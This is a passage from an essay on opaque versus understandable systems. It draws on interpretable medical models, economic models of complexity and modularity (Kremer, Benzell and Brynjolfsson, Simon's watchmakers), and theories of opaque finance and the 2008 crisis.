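The gap between opaque and legible systems has narrowed before. In the 1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. They scored each model by how often it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients, because a legible model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had treated asthmatics with pneumonia so intensively that these patients did better than average, and the network had probably picked up the same pattern. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reported a score of 0.86 for a model that adds up the effects of single factors and pairs of factors, each of which a doctor can inspect on a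 graph. Logistic regression also did better this time, at about 0.84, so better methods can't account for all the improvement.

For tables of meaningful data, the gap is often small and research has reduced it. For language, the gap is very large and researchers have only recently begun to measure it. It could close through more efficient legible networks or better explanations of opaque ones, and nobody has proved either impossible. Gao and colleagues suggest that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A model that has absorbed a billion unrelated facts can't have a short description, but a long one can still be legible if people can look up the part they need, as they do in an encyclopedia. The trade-off would be permanent only if a model's behaviour depended on so many things at once that no part of it made sense separately, as Hillis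 expected of evolved designs. The small circuits for quotation marks and brackets are evidence against this for simple behaviour, but nobody has comparable evidence for the hard tasks that make these models valuable.

How quickly legible models catch up also depends on who funds the research. Rudin points out that a company can sell a secret score for years but can hardly charge for three rules that fit on a card. Researchers routinely learn to build neural networks, while far fewer learn to build legible models, so a large gap in performance may reflect decades of unequal effort. She suggests that governments could ban black boxes for some high-stakes decisions where a legible model performs equally well, though she warns that applying this too broadly could discourage companies from taking part. She also makes the milder proposal of requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report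 how accurate a legible model is at the same job, which would mean trying to build one first.

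## How complexity raises output and multiplies failures

A product that needs many components to work at once may rarely work, even if each component works well alone. Economists have built several models of this problem, and in all of them complexity can make an economy richer but also gives it more ways to fail. The outcome depends on how fast the gains grow compared with the failures.

### One bad seal

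The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the seals that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. He considers a firm whose product requires *n* tasks. A worker's skill *q* is the share of the product's value that survives the task on average. A *q* of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 per cent of its value. If workers make mistakes independently of one another, the firm's expected output is

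*y* = *k*^*α* (*q*₁*q*₂…*q*ₙ) *nB*,

where *k* is capital, *α* measures how strongly output responds to it, and *B* is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake and the firm has one unit of capital.

Because the skills multiply, small flaws compound quickly. If workers do each of 100 tasks correctly 99 per cent of the time, only about 37 per cent of the products work (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent, about 90 per cent work. The firm can't make up for a worker's carelessness by hiring a second careless worker.

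A firm with reliable staff loses the most from one careless worker, so it will pay the most for another reliable one, and skilled people end up working together. Small differences in skill then produce large differences in income. Kremer uses this to partly explain why output per person in the United States was about twenty times that of Bangladesh, after adjusting for prices. In his model, if everyone becomes half as good at two tasks, such as accounting and maintaining machines, output falls by 75 per cent. The reward for being good at any other task falls by the same proportion, which gives people less reason to train for it. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* adds that firms buy many of their inputs from one another, so a weak electricity industry also holds back its customers and their customers. That model can generate fifty-fold differences in income between countries.

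Firms could avoid many of these failures by making simpler things. Kremer therefore lets them choose the number of tasks, and assumes that a more complex product is worth more per task if it works. Leaving capital aside, output per worker is *q*^*n* *B*(*n*), which is highest when

*B*′(*n*)/*B*(*n*) = −ln *q*.

The left side is the proportional gain from one more task, and the right side is the proportional loss from one more chance of a mistake. Suppose *B* rises with the square root of *n*. The best number of tasks is then about 50 when *q* is 0.99 and about 500 when *q* is 0.999. Output per worker roughly triples, but the share of products free of mistakes stays at about 61 per cent because firms use all of the extra reliability to make more complicated things. This fits the fact that rich countries make aircraft while poor ones make textiles, though Kremer grants that such patterns may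 have other causes.

Far fewer products fail if people can catch mistakes early. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if his assistants had done acceptable work on the rest. If workers could detect each faulty step and redo it without damaging the others, 100 tasks at 99 per cent reliability would take about 101 task attempts, and every product would work.

### When another innovation slows growth

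Kremer compares richer and poorer economies but doesn't model how they grow. Benzell and Brynjolfsson model growth in a 2021 working paper, *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*. They start from Martin Weitzman's argument that an economy can never run short of new ideas because new ideas are combinations of old ones. Yet productivity growth has slowed, and they argue this is because complex combinations are hard to carry out.

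In their model an idea has *N* elements and *M*(*N*) fail points, the steps a firm must get right. A firm doesn't know beforehand how well it will manage. The quality *X* of each step is a random number between 0 and 1, and the worst step determines the quality of the whole:

*A* = *P*(*N*) × min(*X*₁, …, *X*_*M*),

where *P*(*N*) is the productivity of an idea that a firm carries out perfectly. The worst of *M* steps averages 1/(*M* + 1), so a firm with one fail point achieves half of the maximum on average, and a firm with nine achieves a tenth.

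Each firm pays a fixed cost *F* to enter the market, finds out its *A*, and then rents capital *K* at interest rate *r* to produce *A*√*K*. The best amount of capital is (*A*/2*r*)², which leaves a profit of *A*²/4*r* − *F*. New firms keep entering and bidding up the interest rate until the average profit is zero. This happens when

*r* = *P*² / [2*F*(*M* + 1)(*M* + 2)].

The paper prints a more complicated formula because one of its equations leaves out an *r*, but in both versions the interest rate rises with *P* and falls with *M*. People save a fixed share *s* of output and capital never wears out, so the economy grows at the rate *sr*. When *M* is large, adding an element raises growth only if

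*P*′(*N*)/*P*(*N*) > *M*′(*N*)/*M*(*N*).

Maximum productivity has to rise by a larger percentage than the number of fail points. Benzell and Brynjolfsson imagine a watchmaker who must align every part with every other part, so a watch with *N* parts has *M* = *N* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 fail points. Going from 100 parts to 101 raises the number of fail points by 2 per cent, from 5,050 to 5,151. If the new part makes a perfect watch only 1 per cent better, growth slows.

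Benzell and Brynjolfsson's finding that growth slows depends on their assumption that every firm uses ideas of the same complexity. If firms could choose, as they can in Kremer's model, they would reject complexity that wasn't profitable. Growth would stop rising, but it wouldn't fall unless competition or some other pressure pushed firms into overly complicated designs.

For large *M* the interest rate depends on the ratio of *P* to *M*, so halving the number of fail points raises growth as much as doubling the maximum productivity. This is why Benzell and Brynjolfsson consider modularity as important as innovation. Suppose the watchmaker divides the parts into *μ* equal modules, aligns the parts within each module, and then aligns the modules with one another. The number of fail points becomes

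*M* = *N* + *N*(*N*/*μ* − 1)/2 + *μ*(*μ* − 1)/2.

A watch with 1,000 parts has 500,500 fail points without modules and 10,450 with 100 modules of ten parts each. In very large systems with *N* parts, the best choice of modules makes fail points grow in proportion to *N*^(4/3) instead of *N*². If maximum productivity grows as *N*^1.5, doubling the number of parts halves the growth rate without modules but raises it by about a quarter with the best choice of modules.

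Firms can also buy a standard part and leave its fail points to the supplier. Occasionally an industry finds a design that is both simpler and better, which Benzell and Brynjolfsson call a Copernican revolution. They compare a 600-horsepower propeller engine, which has 196 labelled parts in its patent drawings, with Frank Whittle's 2,187-horsepower jet engine of 1940, which had about 50. Labels in a drawing are a crude measure of complexity, and later engineers improved Whittle's design by adding to it. But the example shows that higher performance doesn't always require a more complicated machine.

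The evidence for the model is thin. The model implies that the largest firms should grow larger relative to the typical firm as complexity rises, because a few firms get every step nearly right. Payrolls became more skewed in three of the four American sectors that Benzell and Brynjolfsson examined, most of all in retail. The exception was manufacturing, where one would expect many parts that must fit together. Retail chains may also have grown for other reasons, such as their bargaining power with suppliers.

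Two assumptions make complexity matter more in the model than it probably does in reality. The first is that firms never get better at any step, so the average firm with 100 fail points achieves only about 1 per cent of the maximum. The second is that a single improvement in *P* or *M* raises the growth rate forever, whereas in many other growth models it would raise output once.

### Connections and the pace of improvement

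Other researchers have modelled how complexity affects the improvement of a single technology. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, imagine inventors who pick a component at random and try a new version of it. The change also alters the cost of the components that depend on it, so that it affects *d* components in all. The inventors keep the change only if those *d* components become cheaper in total. After many attempts *t*, the cost of the whole technology is roughly proportional to

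*t*^(−1/(*γd*)),

where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve one component. With *γ* at 1, ten times as many attempts cut the cost by 90 per cent if the components are independent, but by only 54 per cent if each one affects two others. In the long run this rate depends on the connections and not on the number of components. A single component with many connections can hold up a whole design, and progress then comes in rare, large steps.

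*Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) looked for this pattern in 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. To estimate how much the parts of each technology interfered with one another, it counted six words, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", in the technology's 100 most-cited patents. Technologies whose patents used these words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the count accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in that rate. But aircraft patents had the most of these words and CT scanner patents the fewest, even though CT scanners are complex machines. The count may partly measure how people in different fields write patents.

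### Adopting complex technology too early

In Benzell and Brynjolfsson's model, a firm that fails harms only itself. In practice its customers may lose an input they need. Brummitt, Huremovic and colleagues (2017), in *Contagious disruptions and complexity traps in economic development*, study how such failures spread. At any time a share *F* of firms is working. Each firm orders inputs from *m* others at random and can produce if at least *τ* of them deliver. A higher *τ* means a more complex product, and *m* − *τ* is the number of spare suppliers. The share of working firms changes according to

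d*F*/d*t* = Pr[Binomial(*m*, *F*) ≥ *τ*] − *F*(1 + *ε*),

where *ε* is a small rate of outside accidents such as fires. Firms choose *m* and *τ* to make

Pr(success) × *τ*^*β* − *αm*

as large as possible. More complex products are therefore worth more, but each supplier costs *α*.

With the values in their main example, *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.4, a firm's best plan when 45 per cent of firms are working is to make a product that needs one input and order it from three suppliers. This succeeds 83 per cent of the time, so the economy becomes more reliable and firms can gradually move on to more complex products. If firms instead jump straight to a product that needs three inputs and order from five suppliers, they still have two spares but succeed only 41 per cent of the time. That leaves fewer working suppliers, and once the share of working firms falls to 40 per cent, the success rate is 32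 per cent. If firms persist, the economy slides into a poverty trap in which people do best by relying on nobody else's inputs, much as subsistence farmers do. If 95 per cent of firms were working, the same three-input product would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

The paper's real-world example is drip irrigation, which delivers water straight to the roots of plants but needs clean water at the right pressure and people who can repair the equipment. Farmers in Israel had great success with it. Farmers in Ethiopia and Zambia had equipment from the same company but lacked dependable water and repairs, and many farmers in sub-Saharan Africa went back to furrows as the buried pipes failed. In parts of India the technology worked because farmers had enough support, even though the equipment was no simpler.

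Rich economies have a different weakness. When suppliers almost never fail, firms save money by giving up their backup suppliers. If 99 per cent of suppliers are working, a firm that needs five inputs and has no backups will succeed only 95 per cent of the time, so failures begin to spread. Output falls until firms choose simpler products or add suppliers, and then the cycle can start again. In 2011 an earthquake closed a Hitachi factory in Japan that made most of the world's airflow sensors, and carmakers on the other side of the world had to cut production.

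Brummitt and colleagues compared the stocks of inputs that firms keep in 95 countries, since stocks protect against late deliveries much as spare suppliers do. As the model implies, stocks are highest in countries of intermediate complexity. But the relationship explains only about 6 per cent of the variation, and the comparison doesn't test whether countries that adopt complex technology early slide backward. Firms in poor countries also don't have to choose their suppliers at random. Kremer mentions that McDonald's could not buy good enough beef in Russia and arranged its own production. Firms can also import parts, which lets them use a complex technology before the surrounding economy is ready for it.

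*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) adds that complex production can make an economy's losses sudden. Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. A link to a working supplier holds with probability *x*. The share *R* of firms that can produce then has to satisfy

*R* = [1 − (1 − *xR*)²]².

As many as 86 per cent of firms can produce when *x* is 0.85, but none can when it is 0.84. If each firm needed just one input, the same change would reduce the share only from 97 per cent to 96. A real economy has many supply networks, so the collapse of one would destroy only part of the economy's output, though it would make inputs scarcer for the other networks. A slight improvement in commercial institutions, such as courts that enforce contracts, can also suddenly make complex production possible.

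### Simon's two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses a story about two watchmakers to illustrate how something with many parts can be finished despite interruptions. Tempus and Hora both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the telephone rings, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

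Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent for each part. Tempus finishes a watch without interruption 0.99^1000 of the time, or about 4 times in 100,000. Hora finishes a subassembly 0.99^10 of the time, or about 90 times in 100, and needs 111 of them for a watch. Simon calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, but he combined the probabilities incorrectly. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, sets out the correct method. On average, finishing an assembly of *k* parts takes

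[(1 − *p*)^(−*k*) − 1] / *p*

steps, where *p* is the chance of an interruption. Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps and Hora 1,174, so Hora is 1,973 times as fast.

Hora's advantage depends on how often the telephone rings. If the chance of an interruption at each step were 1 in 10,000, Tempus would need about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111, because Hora also has to join his subassemblies. Modular design is worth the extra work when things go wrong often enough.

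Simon's other example, about finding a solution, is a safe with ten dials that each have 100 settings. A thief who can test only complete combinations will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief needs about 500. Dividing a system into modules similarly reduces the number of attempts when people can test each module separately.

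Simon also considered why modules make complex systems easier to understand. He called a system nearly decomposable if the connections between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. He imagined a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions inside them. After a few hours the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. He suspected that complex systems without such a structure might largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because people would have to keep track of too many details.

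Modularity is therefore the main alternative to accepting systems nobody understands, and people don't have to find the right modules at the start. Saltzer notes that the World Wide Web and the operating system MS-DOS began with little or no hierarchy and gained some later.

### What modules cost

Modular designs may need extra components, and they can rule out something a customer wants. Saltzer, who lists both drawbacks, adds that designers can find it very hard to choose the right way to divide a system into modules when thousands of ways look equally good. A fixed division can also keep designers from finding a better design. The jet engine eliminated the propeller, so a team assigned to improve propellers would never have produced it.

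Physics makes some machines hard to divide into modules without losing performance. Basnet and Magee summarise work by Daniel Whitney, who compared computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power, such as jet engines. A chip processes information at very low power, and its designers can arrange its electrical properties so that one component hardly affects the next. To make a high-power machine efficient, designers must match its components closely, which ties their behaviour together. High power also produces heat, vibration and other side effects that engineers must spend much of their time controlling. To save weight, they also give some parts several jobs. An aircraft's wing, for example, provides lift and usually holds fuel. A fully modular aircraft would probably be too heavy to compete.

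Even on chips, modules can affect one another in ways their designers didn't intend. In January 2018 researchers announced the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which allowed a program to read data that the processor was supposed to keep from it. To save time, processors carry out some instructions before checking whether they should. They discard the results of those they shouldn't have carried out, but traces remain in the processor's fast memory, and a program can detect them by timing its own operations. Some of the repairs made computers slower, because the designers had gained speed partly from a connection they thought nobody could use.

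Leaks like these make it harder to understand a system one module at a time, and they are especially dangerous in tightly coupled systems. In Simon's building, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperature over several days but would be useless for tracking a fire.

### From complexity to inscrutability

All these models, including Kremer's and Brummitt's, concern complexity and leave out whether anyone understands the products. If 63 per cent of a firm's products fail, its engineers may still be able to explain every failure, just as investigators explained what the cold had done to Challenger's seals. Conversely, people can use something as simple as ether without understanding how it works. The models give some reason to think that high output requires complicated products, but no reason to think that those products must be inscrutable.

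To apply them to inscrutability, researchers would have to specify how complexity affects people's ability to explain a system, and how an explanation affects output. Simon's work suggests that the ability to explain a system depends more on how its parts are connected than on how many there are, but he didn't measure this. An explanation might help workers avoid mistakes, speed up repairs, or help inventors judge which changes are worth trying. McNerney and colleagues have inventors try changes blindly in their model, but acknowledge that an intelligent designer who knew some science should do better.

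The effect on output could also favour opaque systems. If a factory replaced a component that people understand, and that works 99 per cent of the time, with an opaque one that works 99.9 per cent of the time, slightly more of its products would work, which is a gain under Kremer's formula. If it replaced all 100 components this way, the share of working products would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. This assumes that the new components still fail independently of one another, which is hard to establish when nobody can explain them, particularly if they share a design.

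Modularity doesn't settle the matter either, because a module can itself be inscrutable, as the neural network inside the chess program Stockfish is. Developers can test the network by playing thousands of games with it, and replace it if a new one does better. But nobody designed the network's internals as modules, so an engineer can't learn why it rates one position above another by taking it apart the way Hora could take apart a watch.

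## Opaque finance, credit booms and crises

Kremer and the other economists who modelled complex production did not account for how much anyone knows about the product. Economists have modelled knowledge directly in finance, and some of their models show that lenders who don't know what they are lending against can raise output for years. The same ignorance can then turn a small loss into a crisis.

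### Lending without looking

*Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2012) gives the most exact version of the argument. In its model, firms with good projects but no money borrow from households, which have money but no projects. A firm can hide its earnings, so lenders ask for land as collateral. Some of the land has oil under it and the rest is worthless. A lender can drill to find out which, but drilling costs money.

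Suppose 100 firms each need a loan of 7, and each offers as collateral a piece of land that is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. If nobody inspects the land, each piece is worth 8 on average, which covers the loan, so all 100 firms borrow, for a total of 700. If lenders inspect every piece, about 80 firms turn out to have good land, and they borrow about 560 in total. The other 20 or so get nothing, although their projects are just as good.

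Gorton and Ordoñez use a numerical example in which a project triples the money put into it with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses it all. A loan of 7 then produces an average gain of 5.6, so not knowing which land is good adds 112 units of output, besides the saving on drilling. Firms with good land pay for this extra output, because any firm that fails hands over seven-eighths of its land. The lender gets 8.75 if the land is good and nothing if it is bad, an average of 7.

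A lender who drills in secret gains only by avoiding loans that would have gone unpaid and had worthless land behind them. Lenders therefore don't drill as long as

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*K* < *γ*,

where *p* is the chance that the land is good, *q* the chance that the project succeeds, *K* the size of the loan and *γ* the cost of drilling. In the example the left side is 0.2 × 0.4 × 7, or 0.56. If drilling costs 0.7, nobody does it.

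### How the boom ends

Lenders needn't start out ignorant. Suppose everyone knows at first which land is good, but in each period a tenth of the pieces of land change, and each of those has a 0.8 probability of being good, whatever it was before. Since nobody drills to see the result, lenders gradually lose track of which land is good. At the start 80 firms can borrow. After five periods 88 can, after ten 93, and eventually all 100. Output rises throughout, and everyone has behaved rationally.

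Then one good piece in ten turns bad, and nobody knows which. After a long boom, the chance that any given piece is good falls from 0.8 to 0.72. The land is still worth 7.2 on average, which is more than the loan, but the gain from drilling has risen to 0.78 and now exceeds its cost. A firm can keep lenders from drilling by asking for less, up to a maximum of

*γ* / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)],

which is 6.25. If every firm does this, lending drops from 700 to 625. If the firms let lenders drill, only 72 of them borrow and lending drops to 504. With these numbers the firms prefer smaller loans. In Gorton and Ordoñez's own example, where drilling costs half as much, a large enough shock leads to drilling.

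The same shock would do no harm at the beginning, when everyone knows which 80 pieces are good. Each of those would still be good with probability 0.9, a lender would gain only 0.28 by drilling, and the 80 firms would go on borrowing 560. So a given shock does more harm the longer the boom has lasted. But even after the shock, there is more lending in the ignorant economy than in the informed one unless lenders start to drill.

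Gorton and Ordoñez also ask what a planner who cared about later generations would do. Lenders consider only the current loan, but what they learn stays useful until the land's quality changes. If nine pieces in ten keep their quality and the planner discounts the next period by 5 per cent, he treats a drilling cost of 0.7 as about 0.1. The planner therefore wants more information than lenders produce. But he doesn't always want enough to remove the fragility, because drilling would also stop some good projects. In the example of 100 firms, a planner who expected no shocks wouldn't drill at all.

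That conclusion depends on how much damage a crisis does. In the model, output falls and then recovers as the land returns to its usual quality. The model has no banks that could fail, and it leaves out the skills people lose during long unemployment. A planner who expected lasting damage would accept less fragility.

Gorton and Ordoñez also simulate two extreme cases. When drilling is free, output is lower and more volatile, because lending follows every change in the amount of good land. When drilling is impossible, all the land eventually serves as collateral, and shocks don't prompt lenders to investigate. In this model, then, sudden crises come from collateral that people can inspect at a cost, and collateral that nobody could inspect would be safer. This is hard to believe of real collateral, because the result follows from the assumption that everyone always knows the average quality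 of the land, and lenders in a real boom can be wrong about the average too.

Many credit booms end without a financial crisis. Gorton and Ordoñez identified 87 booms in 34 countries between 1960 and 2010, of which 34 ended in a crisis, according to Naked Capitalism's *Good Booms, Bad Booms* (2016), a repost of their summary. The full study, *Good Booms, Bad Booms* (Gorton and Ordonez, 2020), reports that productivity growth rises at the start of a boom and fades faster in booms that end in a crisis. The formula for drilling suggests why fading productivity can lead to a crisis. If the chance that a project succeeds falls from 0.6 to 0.45, the gain from drilling rises from 0.56 to 0.77, and lenders begin to investigate the land even though it hasn't changed. On this account, ignorance is dangerous mainly when borrowers' projects have become worse.

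### Banks that keep secrets

In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, firms can hide their earnings, but nobody hides the quality of the land. *Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) argues that banks hide information deliberately, and that this lets people treat bank deposits as money.

In a numerical version of their argument, a saver has 10 and will urgently need 7 next year. A firm's project costs 5 and will pay 10 in two years with probability 0.8. If the saver funds it, he will have 5 left, which is 2 short. A second saver will arrive next year with 10 and could make up the difference. But she is an expert, and if she reads the firm's file she will know whether the project will succeed.

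On a stock market, everyone can see the file. If it shows that the project will fail, the first saver's shares are worthless by the time he needs to sell them, and he remains 2 short. A bank can keep the file secret. It takes both savers' deposits and pays the first saver his 7 whether or not the project succeeds. The second saver gets 10.5 if the project succeeds and 8 if it fails, or 10 on average, so she is willing to deposit as long as she doesn't know which will happen.

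Finding out would save her 0.4 on average (a 20 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 2), so she won't bother if it costs more than that. If it costs only 0.3, the bank has to make the information less valuable to her, either by promising the first saver 6.5 instead of 7 or by funding only nine-tenths of the project. Banks therefore prefer safe projects that are hard to evaluate, and leave risky or transparent ones to the stock market.

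Dang and colleagues cite evidence that banks know things the market doesn't. Studies found that government examinations of banks, whose results are confidential, produced new information that later showed up in the prices of the banks' bonds and shares. But if examiners can learn the truth by reading the files, the loans can be understood, and they are opaque to the market because the information is kept secret. Kling, in a post also called *Banks as Secret Keepers*, likes the idea that banks know a lot about their assets and issue claims that require little knowledge, but he isn't convinced that their advantage comes from company debt being more opaque than company shares.

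The model also leaves out bank runs and reckless or dishonest bankers, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge. Those are the main reasons people worry about secretive banks. A banker who can hide a bad project from an expert depositor can also hide a loan to a relative.

### Coaxing savers into risk

In *Why is finance so complex?*, a December 2011 post on his blog Interfluidity, Steve Randy Waldman argued that finance exists to persuade people to take risks they would refuse if they understood them. A car factory in a farming country will fail, because nobody nearby can supply its parts or afford its cars. If thousands of people invest at once, enough projects succeed to make the average investor better off. But someone who invests alone can expect to lose, so cautious people hoard, and a poor country can stay poor.

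Banks solve this by promising everyone a safe return. In Waldman's example, the projects return 3 on average if everybody invests, and the bank promises 2 regardless of what anyone else does. Since 2 is better than hoarding, everyone deposits, the projects go ahead on a large scale, and the bankers keep 1. The bank may be unable to keep its promise if the projects do badly, but Waldman says savers believe it anyway, because banks, insurers and governments guarantee one another in such complicated ways that each saver expects somebody else to take the loss. He compares finance to a placebo and thinks that societies which insist on transparency will remain poor.

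Waldman's argument conflates two problems. The first is coordination, which investors could solve openly by pledging money on condition that enough others do the same, and getting it back if too few sign up. Waldman needs opacity only for the second problem, which is that many projects fail even in a boom, and pledges can't change that.

It is doubtful that savers have to be fooled into taking risks. mathbabe's *Complexity and transparency in finance* (2012) points out that people are optimistic about lotteries even though the odds are clear. A lottery ticket costs much less than a pension, so this doesn't settle how people would invest their savings. But Amazon in 1997, Waldman's own example of a risky investment, raised money by selling shares to people who knew they might lose their money. Waldman grants that people will knowingly take such risks during a boom, but says that opacity is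 needed to start one.

Opacity can also scare savers away. One reader told Waldman that he had no idea what banks were doing, so he had put his money into government bonds and gold. Another reply, *You can have opacity and herd goats or you can have transparency* (2011), disputes the history, claiming that finance becomes very opaque mainly in the years before a crisis. If that is right, economies must have financed growth in other ways the rest of the time.

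Waldman qualified his case heavily. In the original post he conceded that opaque finance supplies capital "in bulk, but of low quality" and that its failures can be catastrophic. Some correspondents were outraged, and he later admitted in Interfluidity (2012) that they had a point about his rhetoric. In Interfluidity's *Is opacity an excuse?* he added that finance has to be opaque only to savers. He argued that regulators should see everything and punish misconduct harshly, because savers who can't see what happens to their money can't discipline the people who invest it. He doubted that regulators could manage this, since bankers outnumber them and earn far more.

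### Mortgage securities and 2008

The crisis of 2008 is the main evidence for Gorton and Ordoñez's theory. Before it, banks borrowed heavily through repos, which are usually overnight loans secured by bonds. The bond was often a mortgage-backed security, which entitles its owner to payments from thousands of home loans. Between 1996 and 2007, annual issuance of these securities by private American firms grew more than thirteenfold.

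Overnight lenders had no time to study the collateral, and Gorton and Ordoñez think it was made opaque on purpose. In their model, firms can borrow the most against collateral that looks good and costs a lot to inspect, as complicated claims on housing do.

When house prices fell, repo lenders began to demand more collateral for each loan. A bank that had borrowed $100 against a $100 bond might now get only $90 and have to find the other $10 by the next day. On $1 trillion of bonds, the shortfall would be $100 billion. Lenders withdrew about $1.2 trillion in a short time. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, later testified that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

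Yet the losses on the best-rated securities were small. Gorton and Ordoñez cite the official inquiry into the crisis, which found that by the end of 2009 only about 4 per cent of top-rated subprime securities from 2005 to 2007 had suffered losses or were about to. (Subprime loans went to borrowers with poor credit records.) Another estimate put actual losses on $1.9 trillion of such bonds at 0.17 per cent, or about $3.2 billion, by February 2011. Lenders also distinguished between kinds of collateral, and kept accepting corporate bonds at full value from the soundest dealer banks until after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008.

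This fits the theory that a modest shock made lenders doubt collateral they had never examined, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The figures cover only top-rated securities, and the ones that repackaged riskier pieces of earlier securities lost far more. Some losses had yet to appear in 2011, and governments had spent enormous sums to prevent others. Gorton and Ordoñez also say they don't know how much of the repo collateral consisted of such securities. Opacity was also not the only problem. Schwarcz (2010) blames failures in complex markets on conflicting interests and tight coupling as well as uncertain information, and loans that come due every morning are an extreme case of tight coupling.

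Some of the securities were inscrutable, but a lender could have examined an ordinary mortgage-backed security by checking the loans in it. A few investors, such as Michael Burry, did read the documents and made fortunes by betting against the worst securities. Most people chose not to, which was reasonable for an overnight lender as long as everyone else kept lending.

Inspecting the repackaged securities would have helped less. Haldane calculated in 2009 that an investor who wanted to read everything relevant to the most layered kind would have faced more than a billion pages. Even reading them all would not have shown how likely the underlying mortgages were to default together. Suppose two bonds each have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, and a security loses money only if both do. Its chance of loss is 1 per cent if the defaults are independent and 10 per cent if they always happen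 together. How closely mortgage defaults in different regions were linked depended on what would happen if house prices fell across the whole country. Recent data contained no such fall, so no amount of inspection could have produced a reliable estimate, which makes these securities much closer to being inscrutable. The rating agencies had to assume how closely defaults were linked, and their assumption was too optimistic.

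### Rules that don't need understanding

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, thought that regulators had made finance harder to understand by answering complicated banks with complicated rules. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) compare a regulator to a dog catching a frisbee. The physics of the frisbee's flight is difficult, but the dog catches it by following a simple rule of thumb. Haldane and Madouros think regulators need simple rules too.

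Their main example is the leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total assets. Capital is roughly the money shareholders stand to lose before anyone else does. International rules relied mainly on a different ratio, which weights each asset by its estimated risk. A bank might have 3 of capital and 100 of assets, with 80 in top-rated securities weighted at 20 per cent and the rest at full weight. Its weighted assets are 16 + 20 = 36, so its risk-based ratio is 8.3 per cent, just above the usual minimum of 8. But its leverage ratio is 3 per cent, so a 3 per cent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

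Haldane and Madouros tested simple and complex rules on bank data. The Bank of England's summary of the speech, *The dog and the frisbee*, reports that simple measures such as the leverage ratio did better. New Statesman (2013) quotes Haldane saying they were "ten times better" at predicting which banks would fail. One reason is that data are scarce, so a complex risk model, like a complex credit model, fits mostly noise.

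The evidence comes largely from one crisis, and banks would adapt to a simpler rule. If every asset required the same amount of capital, a bank could raise its profits by buying the riskiest ones. Haldane therefore suggested keeping the risk-based capital ratio and giving the leverage ratio equal standing.

He argues against complicated rules more than for transparent banks. A supervisor can calculate a bank's leverage ratio without understanding its assets, and limiting that ratio limits the damage whatever the assets turn out to be. Dang and colleagues even favour capital requirements because they help banks stay opaque. A bank with more capital can absorb a bad project, so its depositors have less reason to investigate.

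### Financing the same investment openly

Growth wouldn't need opaque finance if savers would provide the same money with full information. Shares are the obvious alternative. In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, collateral matters only because firms can hide their earnings. If lenders could verify earnings, firms could promise investors a share of them, and all 100 firms would get their 7 regardless of what was under their land. A shock to the land would then not affect lending. Ignorance about collateral therefore makes up for lenders' inability to verify earnings, and better accounting and courts could reduce the need for it.

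Shares also do fairly well in the model of secret-keeping banks. Suppose the first saver values money he urgently needs 50 per cent more than other money. To accept the risk of being 2 short, he would want an extra 0.2 on average. The project's average profit is 3, so the firm would pay him and go ahead without secrecy, which would have saved it about 7 per cent of that profit. The same premium could stop a project that only just breaks even.

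Banks could also raise more of their money from shareholders. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that this would cost society little. Shareholders in a bank with capital equal to 20% of its assets face less risk than those in a bank with 3%, so they should accept a lower return. Admati and Hellwig attributed much of the advantage of debt to tax breaks and the expectation of a government rescue. But bank shares don't have a fixed value, so people can't use them to pay their rent. An economy would still need some deposits and safe assets to back them.

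Governments could bear the risk instead. A reader of Waldman's first post pointed out that they can tax people and invest the money, as they did with computers and the internet. Waldman considers this opaque too, because nobody knows in advance whether losses will lead to higher taxes, inflation or less spending on something else. In his sense of the word, an investment is opaque if people will argue afterwards about who should pay. A government can still publish what it is investing in and how much it might lose, which is more than a bank's depositors usually learn. Similarly, deposit insurance lets savers stop worrying about a bank's loans without anyone having to deceive them, because the public guarantee has a stated limit.

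None of this shows that open finance would raise as much money as quickly as opaque finance does. Waldman thought that would take a "wholesale reimagining" of the financial system, which no bank can do alone. If investors underestimate hidden risks, a bank that discloses everything will pay more for funding than its rivals, and may lose business to them until the next crisis. A capital rule that binds every bank removes some of that pressure, but lending can then move to firms outside the rule, as much of it did before 2008.

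## Whether inscrutable systems are less stable

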